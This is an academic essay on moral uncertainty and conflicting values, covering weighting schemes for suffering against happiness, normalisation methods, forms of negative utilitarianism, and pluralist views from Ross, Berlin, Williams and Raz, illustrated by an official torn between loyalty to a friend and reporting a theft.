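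The same problem arises between two exchange rates. Suppose someone is evenly divided between giving suffering a weight of 1 and a weight of 25. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, the average weight is 13 and B is better. If instead a unit of suffering is worth the same on both, a unit of happiness is worth 1 on one view and 1/25 on the other, or 0.52 on average. This is equivalent to giving suffering a weight of about 1.9, so A is better. The two calculations use the same credences and the same rankings for each view, and differ only in whether the higher weight means that suffering matters more or that happiness matters less.

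MacAskill and colleagues reply that many comparisons of this kind make sense. For example, one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures, and it is natural to assume that a human life has the same value on both. Sepielli makes a similar point about a student who comes to suspect that factory farming is as bad as cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be very bad, and it would be odd for her to conclude instead that cruelty to humans might not be so bad. Sepielli thinks that such comparisons are part of the theories people have in mind, even though textbook descriptions leave them out.

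Strict negative utilitarianism can be seen as positive utilitarianism without the value of happiness. If suffering is equally bad on both theories, k is 1. But a negative utilitarian might believe that suffering is far worse than other people realise, which would make k larger. MacAskill and colleagues call a theory "amplified" if it has the same structure as another but higher stakes. They imagine a woman who used to think her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks everyone's matters equally. She may have come to value her family as little as she had valued strangers, in which case disappointment would be fitting, or to value strangers as much as her family. Both changes lead to the same ranking of acts, but the stakes are higher if she came to value strangers more.

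If amplified theories make sense, a person can also be unsure of k and divide their credence among several values. Someone who thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 25 should use the average, 13, and should choose B at p = 0.5. Hedden's result then looks less damaging, because high-stakes possibilities also dominate decisions under factual uncertainty. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody could have dismissed it just because it would dominate the calculation.

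This defence shows that people can believe in a particular k, but it explains less well what would make such a belief true. MacAskill and colleagues reject several explanations before defending a scale of choiceworthiness that exists independently of any theory. They also describe a person who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but who knows how the two would trade off if both did. That knowledge could set the scale between the theory that only pleasure matters and the theory that only achievement does. The official can't set a scale this way, because the official doesn't know how to trade loyalty off against the common good.

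### Variance normalisation

For theories that really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each theory "equal say" by rescaling the theories to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. The method then maximises expected choiceworthiness as before. One argument for it is that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a choice, and a theory's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, measures how far the theory is from rating all options equally.

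An earlier proposal by Ted Lockhart instead treats the best options on each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. This gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into two classes. Suppose a woman is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If Lockhart's method takes the best and worst options from all possible choices, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as that outcome is on the utilitarian one. By this method, she should refuse to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

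Variance normalisation does better in that case, but it has the odd effect that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the two worlds. With A and B as the only options, it sets k at exactly 9, so the theories cancel out at p = 0.5 and the more credible one always wins, as under My Favorite Theory. If we add a world D with 1,000 units of happiness and 500 of suffering, which is worse than A on both theories, the negative theory's values become much more spread out. The method then sets k at about 1.4, and A beats B unless p is below about 0.13.

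Normalising over all possible options, not only those at hand, would prevent this, but it would require a way to decide how much each one counts. Sepielli objects more generally to solutions that impose a scale from outside, because they make what we ought to do depend on which method we picked. He also points out that moral theories are not things we can treat fairly or unfairly.

### When a mixture is just a weight

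Once p and k are fixed, the uncertain person ranks worlds in a familiar way. For a world with happiness H and suffering S, expected choiceworthiness is:

p(H − S) + (1 − p)k(−S) = pH − [p + k(1 − p)]S

Dividing by p, which must be above zero, leaves the ranking unchanged and gives H − wS, where:

w = 1 + k(1 − p)/p

This is the formula for someone who is not uncertain at all and simply gives suffering a weight of w. At p = 0.5 and k = 9, w is 10, which is the point at which A and B were equal in the previous section. Quite different states of mind produce the same weight:

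| Credence in positive utilitarianism (p) | Scale of the negative theory (k) | Equivalent weight (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 5 |

All three people rank every world, and every gamble between worlds, exactly as someone certain that the weight is 5 would. Their choices between worlds would not reveal any uncertainty.

The difference appears when they have a chance to learn. Suppose p is 0.5 and k is 12, so w is 13 and B is better, with an expected choiceworthiness of −30. If this person could find out which theory is true before choosing, they would pick A (worth 900) if the positive theory were true and B (worth −240 on the amplified scale) if the negative one were. Their expected choiceworthiness would rise to 330, so the discovery is worth 360 to them. Someone with a fixed weight of 13 would gain nothing from it. They would even have reason to avoid a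 book that might convert them to a weight of 1, because they would then choose A, which is 240 worse than B by their present values.

This difference is the basis of an argument about AI agents, which holds that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. Suppose an agent values cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent has a reason to study history. Now suppose its values depend instead on a fair quantum coin, which someone tossed inside a sealed box and then destroyed. If the agent thinks it can never learn how the coin landed, it will act from then on as if it had one fixed set of values, an equal mix of the two possible sets.

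The argument is sound as a claim about how uncertainty functions, but it does not show that there is no fact, since the coin did land one way or the other. It still seriously challenges the view that a torn person is ignorant, because Sotala described intrinsic conflicts as ones where it is hard even to imagine a state of the world that would answer the question. If nothing could ever change p, the person would act the same whether or not p is called a credence.

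A moral realist, who believes in moral facts, can reply that "observation" is too narrow. We find the 1,000th digit of π by calculation, not observation, and arguments and intuitions might play a similar role in ethics. Sepielli gives the example of the doctrine of double effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means. If the doctrine is false, there is one fewer possible reason against pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, so it becomes more probable, though not certain, that one ought to push. There may still be other reasons against it. He also suggests that philosophers may be right to give simpler theories more credence, other things being equal. Similarly, someone who finds it incredible that an empty world could be better than a happy one with a single headache might lower their credence in strict negative utilitarianism.

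This reply works for people who would change their minds in response to such considerations and would count the change as learning, but it leaves two difficulties. First, moral philosophers have no agreed procedure like the one for calculating a digit of π, which gives the same answer to everyone who follows it correctly, so a realist needs some other reason to think that intuitions track the truth. Sepielli sees a problem in explaining how one moral claim can be evidence for another if careful thought makes all of them equally accessible. He suspects that some moral knowledge is harder to get than the rest, but does not develop an account of how we get it. Second, someone may have considered every argument they know of and still be at p = 0.5. Unless they find a new argument, they are in the same position as the agent with the destroyed coin.

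### Aird and Sotala on kinds of uncertainty

Sotala raised a version of this issue with Michael Aird (MichaelA in the earlier examples), who had written about how to make decisions under moral uncertainty. Sotala thought that a writer should first say which kind of moral uncertainty a method is for. He argued that when parts of a person's mind fundamentally disagree about what to value, the right approach would be more psychological than decision-theoretic.

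Aird answered that the source of uncertainty matters for how to resolve it, but probably not for how to act while still uncertain. To resolve it, someone who lacks self-knowledge should introspect, and someone who lacks experience should seek it. As for how to act, people can be wrong about the world because they have too little data, bad data, a bad model or too little time to think, and expected value is the standard guide in all these cases. He also noted that academic writers rarely distinguish kinds of moral uncertainty before proposing a rule, though he admitted they might have overlooked the issue. Sotala replied that the distinction made sense to him and that he thought he agreed.

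The agreement is reasonable up to a point, because the two men were mostly concerned with different senses of settling a conflict. Aird wanted a decision, while Sotala wanted to end the disagreement within the person. But Aird's analogy may not fit someone who simply holds two values. His examples of factual uncertainty all involve a claim that is true or false, to which a credence can apply, and this person may have no such claim in mind. Aird later suggested replacing credences with numbers for how important each value feels, which allows the same calculation. By the equivalence above, though, those numbers amount to a fixed weight, which the person could have stated directly if they had known it.

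### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are desires, or something like desires, rather than beliefs about moral facts. If they can account for moral uncertainty, a person could be torn and uncertain even though there is no moral fact to be ignorant of. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that they cannot. MacAskill and colleagues restate his challenge by distinguishing how certain a person is of a moral judgement from how much importance they attach to the matter. Someone may doubt that autonomy has great value while being nearly certain that bodily pleasure has moderate value. A desire has only one strength, so it can represent the person's certainty or the importance of the matter, but not both.

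Non-cognitivists have tried to find a second quantity that could account for certainty. One proposal is that certainty is a desire's resistance to change, but someone who adopts the opinions of each newspaper they read can be completely certain of each opinion while they hold it. Another is that certainty is the strength of a desire to have a desire. MacAskill and colleagues object that if a demon were going to harm your family unless you desired to keep your promises, you would strongly want to have that desire, whether or not you were certain that you had reason to keep them.

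Other proposals add a belief. On James Lenman's account, a person who wonders whether lying is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of themselves, such as a fully informed one, would disapprove of it. Certainty is then an ordinary degree of belief, and importance is the strength of the improved self's disapproval. But the person can also doubt whether the improved self would be right, which the account cannot explain. Michael Ridge tries to account for this doubt by making certainty depend partly on how strongly the person wants to follow such an adviser, relative to their other desires. But then falling in love, or developing a craving for ice cream, would make people less certain of their moral views.

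Sepielli's own earlier proposal uses an attitude called "being for", which comes from Mark Schroeder. To be nearly certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong is to be strongly for blaming it weakly. To suspect that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is to be weakly for blaming it strongly. The strength of being for represents certainty, and the strength of the blame represents how wrong the act is. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this explains how a person can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that a moral claim is true, since that seems to require comparing the strength of a belief with the strength of something that is not a belief. They think moral uncertainty is harder for non-cognitivists to explain than one might expect, but that a solution may still exist.

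Because mixtures and weights are equivalent, non-cognitivists have less to explain. A person's ranking of worlds depends on p and k only through w, so a single ratio between the strengths of two desires can explain every choice between A and B. However, this ratio cannot explain why the person treats further moral inquiry as a way of finding something out.

Makins keeps credences in moral theories but replaces the disputed scale with a psychological one. Where MacAskill and colleagues ask how choiceworthy an option is on a theory, he asks how much the agent would desire the option on the supposition that the theory is true. Writing d(A|T) for that desire, the quantity to maximise is:

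ED(A) = P(T₁) × d(A|T₁) + P(T₂) × d(A|T₂) + … + P(Tₙ) × d(A|Tₙ)

All the numbers now measure the strength of one person's desires, so there are no separate scales to match. The method can also handle rules that come with no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments. A theory with enormous stakes need not dominate, because instrumental rationality does not require anyone to care about morality to any particular degree. Suppose someone would prefer A to B by 6 if the positive theory were true, and B to A by 10 if the negative theory were. They should choose A if p is above 0.625. This corresponds to a k of 15, which is now a fact about the person rather than about morality.

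Makins considers the objection that desires under different suppositions are not comparable, because a supposition is a standpoint from which someone evaluates things. He answers that we easily compare beliefs under different suppositions. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. This reply shows that the comparison is meaningful, but not that everyone has an answer. Makins's rule is a theory of instrumental rationality and takes the strengths of the agent's desires as given. The official may have no settled view of how strongly they would want to report the theft if the common good had priority, compared with how strongly they would want to keep quiet if loyalty did. Without that comparison, they cannot apply the rule.

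## The view that all values can be weighed against each other

Makins's rule does not help someone who cannot compare how much two values matter. Many philosophers doubt that such a comparison is ever missing. They think one side of a conflict outweighs the other, even if the person has not worked out which. The monists among them think there is only one final value, which people can use to decide between all the lesser ones. The pluralists among them think there are many final values, but that people can still compare them.

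### One value as umpire

John Stuart Mill gave a classic monist argument in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Rules such as "stand by your friends" and "protect public money" sometimes conflict. If each rule has independent authority, no higher principle can settle the conflict, and people are free to follow their own wishes. But if all the rules get their authority from happiness, then happiness can serve as a "common umpire" between them, and the official's question would be about the means to happiness.

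This shows why a single final value would be useful, but not that there is only one. An official who values loyalty apart from its effects has a second final value, and utility cannot serve as the umpire, as Mill proposed, when the two conflict.

Monism does not guarantee an exchange rate either. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) quotes Mill's view that people who know two pleasures well may refuse to give up one for any quantity of the other. On that view, no number of warm baths could make up for never hearing music again, even though both are pleasures. A monist also has to decide how suffering counts against happiness, which is the dispute about the weight w.

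### Many values that remain comparable

Pluralists distinguish measuring from comparing. As Chang explains in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, two things are incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if no comparison, such as "better than", holds between them. (Some writers use "incommensurable" for both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes.) Justice and mercy may share no unit, but a state policy of proportionate punishment still does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden who lets one driver off a ticket. The official might therefore rank silence and reporting without assigning a number to either.

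Every comparison is made in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, but not for writing on a blackboard. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang calls this respect the "covering value" and uses it to argue against the idea that some things are too different to compare.

Chang argues that the different merits of music and painting don't make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable in creativity. Her example is Talentlessi, a very bad painter whose work has the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo's, including technical skill, but very little of each. If the difference in merits made comparison impossible, Mozart and Talentlessi would be incomparable too, but Mozart is obviously more creative. Chang calls this a comparison between a "notable" example of a value and a "nominal" one.

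She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, leading from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. A slight improvement in a painter surely cannot make him incomparable with Mozart. Since Mozart can be compared with Talentlessi, he can be compared with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo.

We can build a similar series from the official's case. Suppose the friend once saved the official's life, and has now taken a box of pens from the office. Loyalty easily outweighs the loss to the public. We then make the theft a little larger each time, until it leaves a clinic without medicines. If the official can compare loyalty with the loss of the pens, and no small increase makes comparison impossible, then the official can compare loyalty with every theft in the series.

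The first half of Chang's argument is convincing. A difference in kind between two values cannot by itself make every choice between them incomparable. The second half is less secure, because it resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Chang uses a related argument to defend parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that this related argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with", much as the puzzle exploits the vagueness of "heap". Even if both halves of Chang's main argument succeed, they show only that some comparison holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, and leave open who is more creative.

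Chang thinks a choice can be justified only if the options can be compared. A judge who has to award a piano prize for musical talent, but cannot compare the two finalists, could choose the one who tried harder or the one whose uncle paid for the event. Either way, the judge would be answering a different question from the one the judge was supposed to answer. Similarly, an official who reports the theft because it is the safer way to keep a job has made a decision without ranking loyalty against the common good.

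### Ross's prima facie duties

W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) contains the best-known account of how to weigh values without a formula. Ross complained that utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries of our actions. Other people may also be our friends, children or creditors, and each of these relations gives us its own moral reason. Ross called such reasons "prima facie duties". They always count in favour of an act, but a weightier duty can override them.

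His first list contained duties of fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He then shortened it by treating justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence. Other familiar duties are compounds of these. The duty not to lie, for example, combines the duty not to injure people with an implicit promise to speak truthfully.

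Loyalty is not on Ross's list of duties, so an official who follows him would have to break it down into duties that are. Part of it may be gratitude for past help, and part may be fidelity to an unspoken promise between friends. But the official also promised to look after the fund, so fidelity is a reason both for and against reporting. Beneficence is a further reason to report, because other people need the money.

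The weight of beneficence in a given case depends only on how much more good one act would do than another. Suppose reporting would do slightly more good than silence. A utilitarian would have to report, but Ross's official might be right to keep quiet, because gratitude has weight apart from the good it produces. For reporting to be right, the extra good would have to outweigh gratitude. How much extra good that takes depends on the case, and Ross gives no rule for working it out. He does think some duties are generally weightier than others. The duty not to harm, for instance, is stricter than the duty to help, so we may not kill one person to keep another alive.

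Critics have called Ross's theory an unconnected heap of duties that gives no guidance when they conflict. McNaughton replies in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that Ross reduces the many rules of ordinary morality to a few basic ones, which is also what utilitarians try to do. People can argue about the list by showing that one duty is a case of another, or that something is missing. Having five basic duties doesn't make the theory a heap, just as having five axioms doesn't make Euclid's geometry a heap.

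On the second charge, McNaughton points to Ross's general rankings. Ross wrote that benevolence should override a promise only when the good at stake is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". This may mean that no amount of good could justify breaking a sufficiently solemn promise. McNaughton finds that implausible, but he finds it less implausible that no amount of good could justify killing an innocent child. If he is right, a theory based on weighing can still include some things that nothing outweighs.

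McNaughton answers the charge of disorder well, but only partly answers the charge about guidance. General rankings help when one side is clearly stronger. In a close case, Ross relies on judgement, and two careful people who judge differently have no further procedure to follow. Ross can say that one of them is mistaken, but he gives no guidance to an official who has considered every duty and still cannot judge which is weightier.

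### Forms of negative utilitarianism

The dispute between positive and negative utilitarianism is a harder test for the view that all values can be weighed against each other, because many negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Toby Ord distinguishes four forms of negative utilitarianism. The table applies them to the two worlds from earlier, A (1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering) and B (200 and 20).

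| Form | How happiness counts | Better world |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not at all | B |
| Lexical | Only as a tie-breaker when suffering is equal | B |
| Lexical threshold | It can outweigh suffering up to some threshold, but not beyond it | B, if only A is beyond the threshold |
| Weighted | It can outweigh any suffering, at a rate that favours suffering | A if w is below 10, B if w is above 10 |

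Other people sound like negative utilitarians but are classical utilitarians who believe that relieving suffering usually does more good than promoting happiness. New facts could settle a disagreement with them, since they weigh suffering against happiness the same way other classical utilitarians do.

Ord argues against the strict view with a utopia that contains great joy and no suffering. Suppose it is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its people with no pleasures except potatoes and muzak. On the strict view, this would be no loss. The lexical view avoids that result. But suppose one inhabitant will prick a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and we can prevent this only by reducing everyone to potatoes and muzak. The lexical view would require us to do it, even though the inhabitant would think the smell of the rose was worth the prick.

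His objection to the weighted form is about what the units measure. If units of happiness and suffering were defined as morally equal, w would be 1, so they have to measure something else, such as how much an experience adds to or takes away from a person's own well-being. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering, perhaps from hard training, in return for 10 units of happiness. Each person would be 5 units better off. But if w is 3, the value of the change is 10 − 15 = −5 per person, so the change is bad overall even though it is good for everyone.

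This is a strong argument for giving ordinary discomfort a low weight. It is a weaker argument against a threshold, because people also refuse some trades. Many would refuse 70 years of the worst possible torture no matter how much bliss followed, and might still refuse if they knew exactly what both would be like. If they are right to refuse, a theory that forbids the trade does not make them worse off.

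### The world-destruction objection

Popper disowned negative utilitarianism in response to an objection from R. N. Smart. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the theory would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought this plainly wicked. He added that the theory would allow a state to license painless murders. Even a stabbing might be justified, since it may hurt less than the toothache and illness the victim would otherwise have had. A positive utilitarian can reply that the victims would also have had a great deal of happiness.

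Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, answers that positive utilitarianism has similar implications. Suppose a paradise contains 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering. Someone can painlessly kill all its inhabitants and replace them with beings who will have 1,200 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 1,000 to 1,150, so the killing is right according to positive utilitarianism, but wrong according to the strict negative theory because suffering increases.

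Positive utilitarians might say that such a killing would almost never be the best option in real life, or that good people should develop a character that rules it out. Negative utilitarians can say the same about Smart's ruler. Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent suffering, which he compares to putting down an injured animal, is less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness. According to a reply from the Center for Reducing Suffering, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism.

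Knutsson's argument succeeds against anyone who uses Smart's case to choose the positive theory over the negative one. On both theories, whether an act is right depends only on the well-being that results, so killing is right when it leads to a better total. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to doubt both theories.

But Smart's case also relies on the judgement that a happy world with a little suffering is better than no world at all. The replacement cases do not count against this judgement, but Knutsson rejects it on other grounds. He denies that anything is positively good for anyone. When he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. He attributes other people's reports of positive experiences to a disagreement about what to call positive. He writes that the two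 sides then seem to have reached "fundamental judgments or opinions", and he is unsure what more anyone could say.

### A chain of slightly milder pains

Ord's argument against a threshold relies on a series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. It seems that each pain can be only finitely many times as bad as the next. If each is 10 times as bad as the next and there are 50 steps, the agony is 10⁵⁰ times as bad as the pinprick, which is still finite. If one happy year can make up for a pinprick, 10⁵⁰ happy years can make up for the agony. A defender of the threshold who avoids this conclusion by denying that every step is finite has to say that some barely noticeable difference makes one pain infinitely worse than another.

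Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a more careful result about goods, which applies equally to pains. Call one pain *weakly inferior* to another if enough instances of it are worse than any number of instances of the other, and *strongly inferior* if a single instance is. If the first pain in a series is weakly inferior to the last, then some pain in the series is weakly inferior to the next. The proof assumes that any two collections of pains are comparable and that "at least as bad as" is transitive. Suppose no pain in the series were weakly inferior to the next. Then for any number of the first pain, some number of the second would be at least as bad, then some number of the third, and so on to the last. So the first pain would not be weakly inferior to the last, which contradicts the starting assumption.

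However, this allows a gradual change. In an example adapted from theirs, the first severe pain has a badness of 5, the first moderate pain 3 and the first mild pain 2. Each further pain of the same severity adds half as much badness as the one before.

| Pain | One | Two | Three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

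Three mild pains are worse than one moderate pain, and three moderate pains are worse than one severe pain. But nine mild pains are not worse than one severe pain, because no number of mild pains reaches 5, the badness of one severe pain. Severe pain is therefore strongly inferior to mild pain, although no pain in the table is strongly inferior to the next. Neighbouring pains are only weakly inferior, as the theorem requires. For example, two severe pains, at 7.5, are worse than any number of moderate ones.

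In this example, each mild pain matters less the more mild pains there already are, so if a thousand strangers have a headache, yours adds almost nothing to the total badness. That is hard to believe, since their headaches do not make yours hurt less. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the badness of each pain does not depend on how many others there are, some pain in the series must be strongly inferior to its neighbour.

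In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) suggests how such a view might apply to real suffering. Perhaps enough stubbed toes could be worse than one second of torture, but no number could be worse than some longer period of it. Or perhaps three methods of torture used together cause unbearable suffering, while any one of them alone does not. These examples make the view easier to understand because unbearability could explain the change. But we can insert a series of slightly milder pains between the torture and the stubbed toe, and the theorem then requires weak inferiority between two nearly identical pains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow that someone might accept this and conclude that weak inferiority need not be a radical difference. They also say that such a relation may seem counterintuitive between experiences that differ only slightly in intensity.

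Another reply is that the chain argument may be invalid. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, considers what happens if statements can be true to a degree, so that it becomes slightly truer that a man is bald each time he loses a hair. The argument is then valid on some definitions of transitivity and invalid on others. Knutsson doubts most of the definitions that make it valid, though he thinks a few might be acceptable.

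Rejecting the threshold has costs of its own. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold from two claims that many people find plausible:

- Some number of lives spent in torture is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However many good lives we add to a population, we make things worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not quite worth living.

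Mogensen also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. With these assumptions, the first claim implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lives that are not quite worth living. By the second claim, enough of those lives outweigh any number of good ones. So no number of good lives can make up for a single tortured life.

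People who use a finite exchange rate and add up the results have to reject the first claim. If a tortured life counts as −1,000 and a life not quite worth living as −1, ten billion tortured lives are less bad than any number of lives not quite worth living above ten trillion. One could instead reject the second claim and hold that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen does not endorse the threshold, and thinks its most serious drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable.

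### Using cases to find a weight

These arguments reason about final values, not about the means to achieve them. Ord and Smart apply a principle to a case and ask whether we can accept the result, while the chain argument and Mogensen's proof show that several attractive claims cannot all be true. This counts against the idea that final values are beyond reasoning altogether, but it does not affect Sotala's narrower claim about instrumental considerations.

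Judgements about cases can also limit an exchange rate. Suppose someone thinks that a world with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is better than an empty world. Their w must be below 100. If they approve of Ord's trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, w must be below 2. But if they judge world B to be better than world A, w must be above 10. Consistency requires them to give up the trade, the judgement about A and B, or the assumption that a single weight applies to both mild and extreme suffering, but it does not determine which.

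These limits apply only to people who share the judgements behind them. Anyone who approves of Ord's trade already holds that ten units of happiness outweigh five of suffering, and Knutsson, who thinks that nothing is better than neutral, has no reason to agree. The arguments can narrow w to a small range for people who agree about enough cases, and everyone else can use them to see what each weight would commit them to.

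The official may do better with this method than the utilitarians, because the official needs to rank only two options, which does not require a general exchange rate. The official is probably unsure about a range of thefts between the box of pens and the clinic's medicines, and can find roughly where that range begins and ends by comparing imagined cases. If the friend's theft lies outside the range, the official already has a ranking, but if it lies inside, more comparisons may only confirm that the official cannot say which option is better.

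## The view that some conflicts have no right answer

If an official has compared many cases and still cannot say whether silence or reporting is better, the reason may be that neither is better. Philosophers have defended weaker and stronger versions of this idea. Isaiah Berlin argued that serving one ultimate value can mean permanently losing another, which is compatible with every conflict having a right answer. Joseph Raz argued that sometimes neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. Defenders of moral dilemmas hold that sometimes every option is wrong.

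### Berlin on values that collide

Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, explained how he came to his view in a prize address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. As a student, he found the same three beliefs in nearly all the great philosophers he read: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt the third. A republic on the Roman model needs bold and forceful citizens, and Machiavelli thought that such people would trample on anyone who lived by Christian humility. Machiavelli preferred Rome but did not condemn the Christian virtues, and he recognised no higher standard for choosing between the two moralities.

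Berlin concluded that ultimate values can conflict between civilisations, between two people or within one person, and that such a conflict does not show that one of the values is false. For example, complete liberty for the powerful deprives the weak of a decent life, and an artist may produce a masterpiece but leave a family in squalor. "We are doomed to choose", he wrote, "and every choice may entail an irreparable loss." In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) had already concluded, much like Weber, that where people agree on ends, only technical questions about means remain.

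Berlin thought the idea that a better world could remove conflicts between values was incoherent. In his view, anyone who promises a world in which perfect justice and perfect mercy never conflict must mean something else by "justice" and "mercy". Williams credits him with this insight in *Conflicts of values* (online edition 2012), restating it as the claim that we cannot conceive of a situation in which all conflict between values has disappeared without the loss of any value.

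The argument fits some pairs of values better than others. Justice and mercy can require different treatment of the same offender, so it is hard to see how anyone could fully achieve both. But "loyalty" and "the common good" would each keep their meaning in a world where friends never steal, so the official's loss comes from bad luck, not from the concepts.

A choice can have a right answer even when it involves an irreparable loss. Someone who can carry only one of two paintings out of a burning house loses the other forever, even if the one they save is obviously greater. Ross could agree with Berlin about loss and still hold that one duty is weightier. Berlin asked how much of one value we should sacrifice to another and found "no clear reply", but he added that in concrete situations not every claim has equal force. He was denying that values have a fixed order, which is compatible with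 ranking the options in a particular case.

His political argument was that people who believe in a final harmony of all values will think any sacrifice justified to achieve it. He blamed this belief for much of the mass killing of the twentieth century. That is a good reason to fear people who hold the belief, but a dangerous belief can still be true, so the case against it has to rest on the conceptual argument.

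### Pluralism and relativism

Berlin called his position pluralism and objected when people took it for relativism. A relativist, as he used the word, treats a difference in values like a preference for coffee over champagne, with nothing more to be said about it. A pluralist thinks that people can pursue many different ends and still be fully rational, and that outsiders can understand those ends even when they reject them. Berlin thought the list of such ends was long but limited. If people worshipped trees only because trees are made of wood, and could give no other reason, he would not know what they meant. He also refused to compromise on slavery, ritual murder or torture for pleasure.

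If loyalty were a taste, the official could escape the conflict by ceasing to care about friends, just as someone who stops liking coffee loses nothing by going without it. On Berlin's view, loyalty would still matter, and the official would no longer recognize that it did.

However, Berlin defined objective values as the ends that people pursue for their own sakes, and his test is whether others can imagine pursuing them. This test shows only what people can value. We can understand someone who lives for revenge without thinking that revenge is worth living for. Berlin's appeal to values that most people have shared throughout history excludes some of these ends, but it does not explain why all the remaining ones are valuable.

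### Regret after the best choice

Bernard Williams studied what remains of a conflict after the person has chosen. In *Problems of the Self*, he argues that a belief does not survive the decision that it is false. A father who accepts that his son drowned may feel regret, but because he wanted his son to live, not merely because he had believed him alive. An unsatisfied desire can return by itself as regret for what the person missed.

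Williams thought that moral claims resemble desires in this respect. Someone who breaks a promise while acting for the best may regret it and try to make it up to the other person. We cannot explain this regret as a natural dislike of causing pain, because it depends on the thought that promises matter.

A critic might say that people who are sure they acted for the best are irrational to feel this regret. Williams replied that decent people do feel it, and that regretting a broken promise is a reassuring sign that someone takes promises seriously. The critic could answer that the regret is irrational but not a fault. That would mean admirable people are sometimes irrational, which Williams allowed might be correct.

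Williams's most extreme case is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who killed his daughter so that his fleet could sail for Troy. Williams described two ways Agamemnon might lie awake afterwards. He might be certain that there was no better thing to do, or he might be convinced that he did the better thing and still be in agony. The choice had a right answer in the second version, so we cannot tell from regret alone which version we are in.

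The regret does count against any theory on which the losing side of a conflict was only a mistake, since the fitting response to escaping a mistake would be relief. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought that a person in a conflict must modify at least one of the principles behind it. Williams objected that the person would then face the same situation again without conflict. But an official who has reported one friend may find it just as hard to report another. The view that a torn person is ignorant of a moral fact can avoid this objection if the unknown fact is which value has priority, not whether loyalty matters.

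Fives (2024) argues that Williams's account needs a further step to explain why a person should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Many defeated reasons give no cause for regret. The official may also have wanted to avoid the paperwork, but nobody would expect the official to regret doing it after making a report. A plausible explanation is that the official left the friend's claim unmet, whereas no one had a claim that the official should avoid the paperwork.

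### The small-improvement argument

The standard argument that some options have no ranking starts from an ordinary choice. In an example of the kind that Raz, a legal philosopher, made familiar in the 1980s, Maya could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and she knows both lives well. The argument then runs:

1. Law is not a better career for Maya than music, and music is not better than law.
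2. Law with an extra £50 a year is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £50 is still not better than music.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music.
5. So law and music are not equally good.
6. So neither is better, and they are not equally good.

Step 4 is like weighing two bags on a scale. If they balance exactly, adding a coin to one tips the scale. An extra £50 does not settle Maya's choice, so the two careers were not equally good.

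The first and third steps are open to challenge. Suppose I lift two suitcases and cannot tell which is heavier. If someone slips a coin into one, I still cannot tell, but I would be wrong to conclude that the suitcases have no order by weight. Perhaps Maya's careers also have an order that she cannot detect. A defender of the argument can reply that a scale would reveal the hidden fact about the suitcases, whereas it is hard to say what the hidden fact about the careers would be once Maya knows everything about both. This reply is persuasive for careers, because what is good for Maya depends partly on Maya, but it will not convince a realist who thinks that people can know all the ordinary facts and still miss a moral one.

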